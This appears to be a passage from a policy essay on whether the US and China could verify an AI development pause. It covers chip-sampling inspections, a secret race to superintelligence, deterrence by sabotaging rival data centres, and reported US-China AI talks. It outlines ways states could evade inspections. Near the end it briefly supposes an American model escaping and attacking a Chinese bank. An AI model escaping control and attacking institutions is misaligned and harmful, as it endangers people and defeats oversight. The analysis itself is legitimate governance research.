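Large data centres are also hard to hide. They use as much electricity as a city, give off heat that satellites can see, and need builders, transformers and cooling equipment. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. If a treaty required both countries to switch off every large data centre, inspectors could check compliance by looking at the power supply. But both countries would want to keep running the models they already have, so inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

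The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of how it trained the model. Inspectors would take some snapshots, repeat a small part of the training from the records, and check whether they got the same weights. If they didn't, the developer would have to explain why. The inspectors could repeat the training in a data centre that both sides trusted, so that neither could steal the other's models.

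Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and can recognise a banned run, they have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

Inspectors can't sample chips that nobody has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. After the war it learned that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done in the complex its inspectors had been visiting. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that agree to them.

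A hidden AI project would be slower than an open one, but better algorithms could shorten the delay. If a leading model takes 100,000 chips three months to train, a secret project with 5,000 smuggled chips would take five years. Algorithms are the part of AI development that inspectors can check least, because a better training method may be a page of mathematics that a researcher can memorize. If better methods halve the computing power needed each year, a secret project that started two years later could train the same model on 5,000 chips in 15 months, and one that started three years later could do it in seven and a half.

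A limit on chips becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Countries could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller projects. Countries could also restrict experiments, since researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which ideas work, and a real pause would slow this research anyway. Inspections will probably never rule out cheating permanently, but at best they make it slow and risky for long enough to be worth having.

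### A secret dash

Aschenbrenner thinks that isn't good enough, because secretly racing to superintelligence would still be too easy and too rewarding for either side to trust the other. He adds that climate treaties have not gone well, though they address a much easier problem.

Whether a dash would succeed depends on how far the country is from superintelligence and how soon others notice. Suppose two countries pause when superintelligence is 12 months of work away. One cheats, and the other finds out after three months and resumes work. The cheating country is then three months ahead with nine months to go, so the other is in a worse position than before the pause but could still win. If both had paused with only two months of work left, the cheating country would finish before the other noticed.

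Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore much stronger against a last-minute pause than against an early one. He imagines a close race in which both governments already believe superintelligence is near. Anyone who accepts his reasoning should want an agreement before that point, or at least to have the inspectors ready. But governments feel the need for a pause most strongly when a pause would be least stable, and nobody can say with confidence how many months away superintelligence is.

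Countries could also agree to make a dash slower. If each stored some of its chips under the other's supervision, a country that cheated would have to seize its stored chips openly or start with fewer. But the country that had complied would also need time to recover its chips, so the agreement would have to let both sides recover them equally fast.

A government would be tempted to break a pause and race in secret only if it expected to control the AI it built. A small secret team with stolen chips and no outside reviewers would be poorly equipped to do that. The main danger therefore comes from a government that underestimates the risk of disaster, and showing both governments the same evidence about that risk would help.

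Aschenbrenner wants to offer China an agreement once America is clearly about to win the race. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on who may build it. This avoids the problem of a dash, because by then China would be too far behind to catch up. But it gives China no way to make America keep its promises. Chinese leaders who foresaw such an offer might prefer to race, steal or attack while they still could.

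### Threatening sabotage

A country that could stop a rival's bid for AI dominance would have less to fear from one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring such bids with the threat of sabotage, since a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has no reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres or their power supply with malware and, as a last resort, bomb them.

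If the threat of sabotage works, neither country has to win the race to be safe. America could slow down for longer than its lead because it could still stop China from finishing. China could also stop America, which many American defenders of racing would dislike, but restraint is acceptable to both countries because each can stop the other. The threat could also enforce a treaty, since a country that broke it by racing ahead would face sabotage.

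Deterrence by threat of sabotage requires each country to see the other's project in time, to be able to damage it, and to be willing to do so despite the danger of war. The RAND commentary that doubted anyone would believe such a threat mainly concerns the last two conditions. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. That might make the threat more believable, but it would also make attacks more tempting.

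Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation to deterrence, and accept only that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be another alternative to racing. One of their main objections to racing is that it makes nuclear war more likely, and a badly designed threat of sabotage could do the same. A government might misread a rival's intentions and attack a project that was not meant to dominate anyone.

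A country could easily mistake a rival's ordinary AI work for a bid for dominance, because nobody has agreed on what counts as one. The data centre that trains a superintelligence might look just like one that trains a better office assistant. If a country's spies had a 5 percent chance of making this mistake each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 40 percent, or 64 percent with two countries watching each other. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but each would come when waiting seemed dangerous.

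Sabotage may also gain less time than its supporters hope. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. An AI developer that lost a training run could resume from its last saved copy of the model, unless the attacker had tampered with that too.

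RAND's "Rideout" strategy takes its name from nuclear planning, where a country rides out an attack if it survives and can still retaliate. With AI, a country would protect its nuclear forces, power grid and government well enough to survive if a rival got superintelligence first. It could then safely come second for a while, as York thought the United States could with the hydrogen bomb. But if superintelligence is decisive, no such preparations will be enough.

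### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Inspections and deterrence work better if the two governments talk to each other. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to start new ones on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the new talks would teach Washington about Chinese advances and weaknesses. If so, even talks that produce no agreement could help America judge how long its lead is.

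*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session of the new talks took place in the United States in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said it respected the American wording, but it kept calling the technology artificial intelligence.

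InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the incident channel was announced without a starting date, and that neither side had said which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

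Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Wanting moderate regulations is quite different from wanting to leave AI exactly where it is.

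The most specific result was the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored, and that they have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. The promise would be among the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to check whether each commander thinks before approving a machine's advice, which is much harder than counting chips. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has wanted AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

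The next exchange was due by the end of November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the exchange took place, and no result is known.

So far the dialogue has not limited what either country may build. Bessent says the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that America "must stay ahead". Someone who thinks China will never accept a pause has no reason to change their mind yet. But a working incident channel could make both countries safer even while they raced. Without one, if an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an act of war. And if the two governments learned to test models in similar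 ways, they would later find it easier to agree on which ones were too dangerous to build.

### Which pauses the argument reaches

The racing argument is strongest against a unilateral pause that lasts longer than the lead, because a rival could then overtake. Of the four alternatives, only deterrence removes that problem, and only if the threat of sabotage works.

The "no choice but to race" argument doesn't count against a conditional pledge to stop, because a country that has made one keeps working until its rivals stop. The argument also has little force against a slowdown shorter than America's lead, provided that America can measure the lead, protect its models from theft and keep some of the lead in reserve. A defender who still objects to such a slowdown has to argue that the last few months of the lead are worth more than the safety work America could do in them.

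The argument depends on Aschenbrenner's claim about a secret dash to rule out a verified mutual pause. That claim is plausible for a pause on the edge of superintelligence, but much weaker for one that begins earlier with inspectors in place. Defenders of the argument are right that this option isn't available today, since nobody has built the inspection system, but that is largely because governments have not tried. America and China could start building it while both continued to develop AI, without weakening either country's position.
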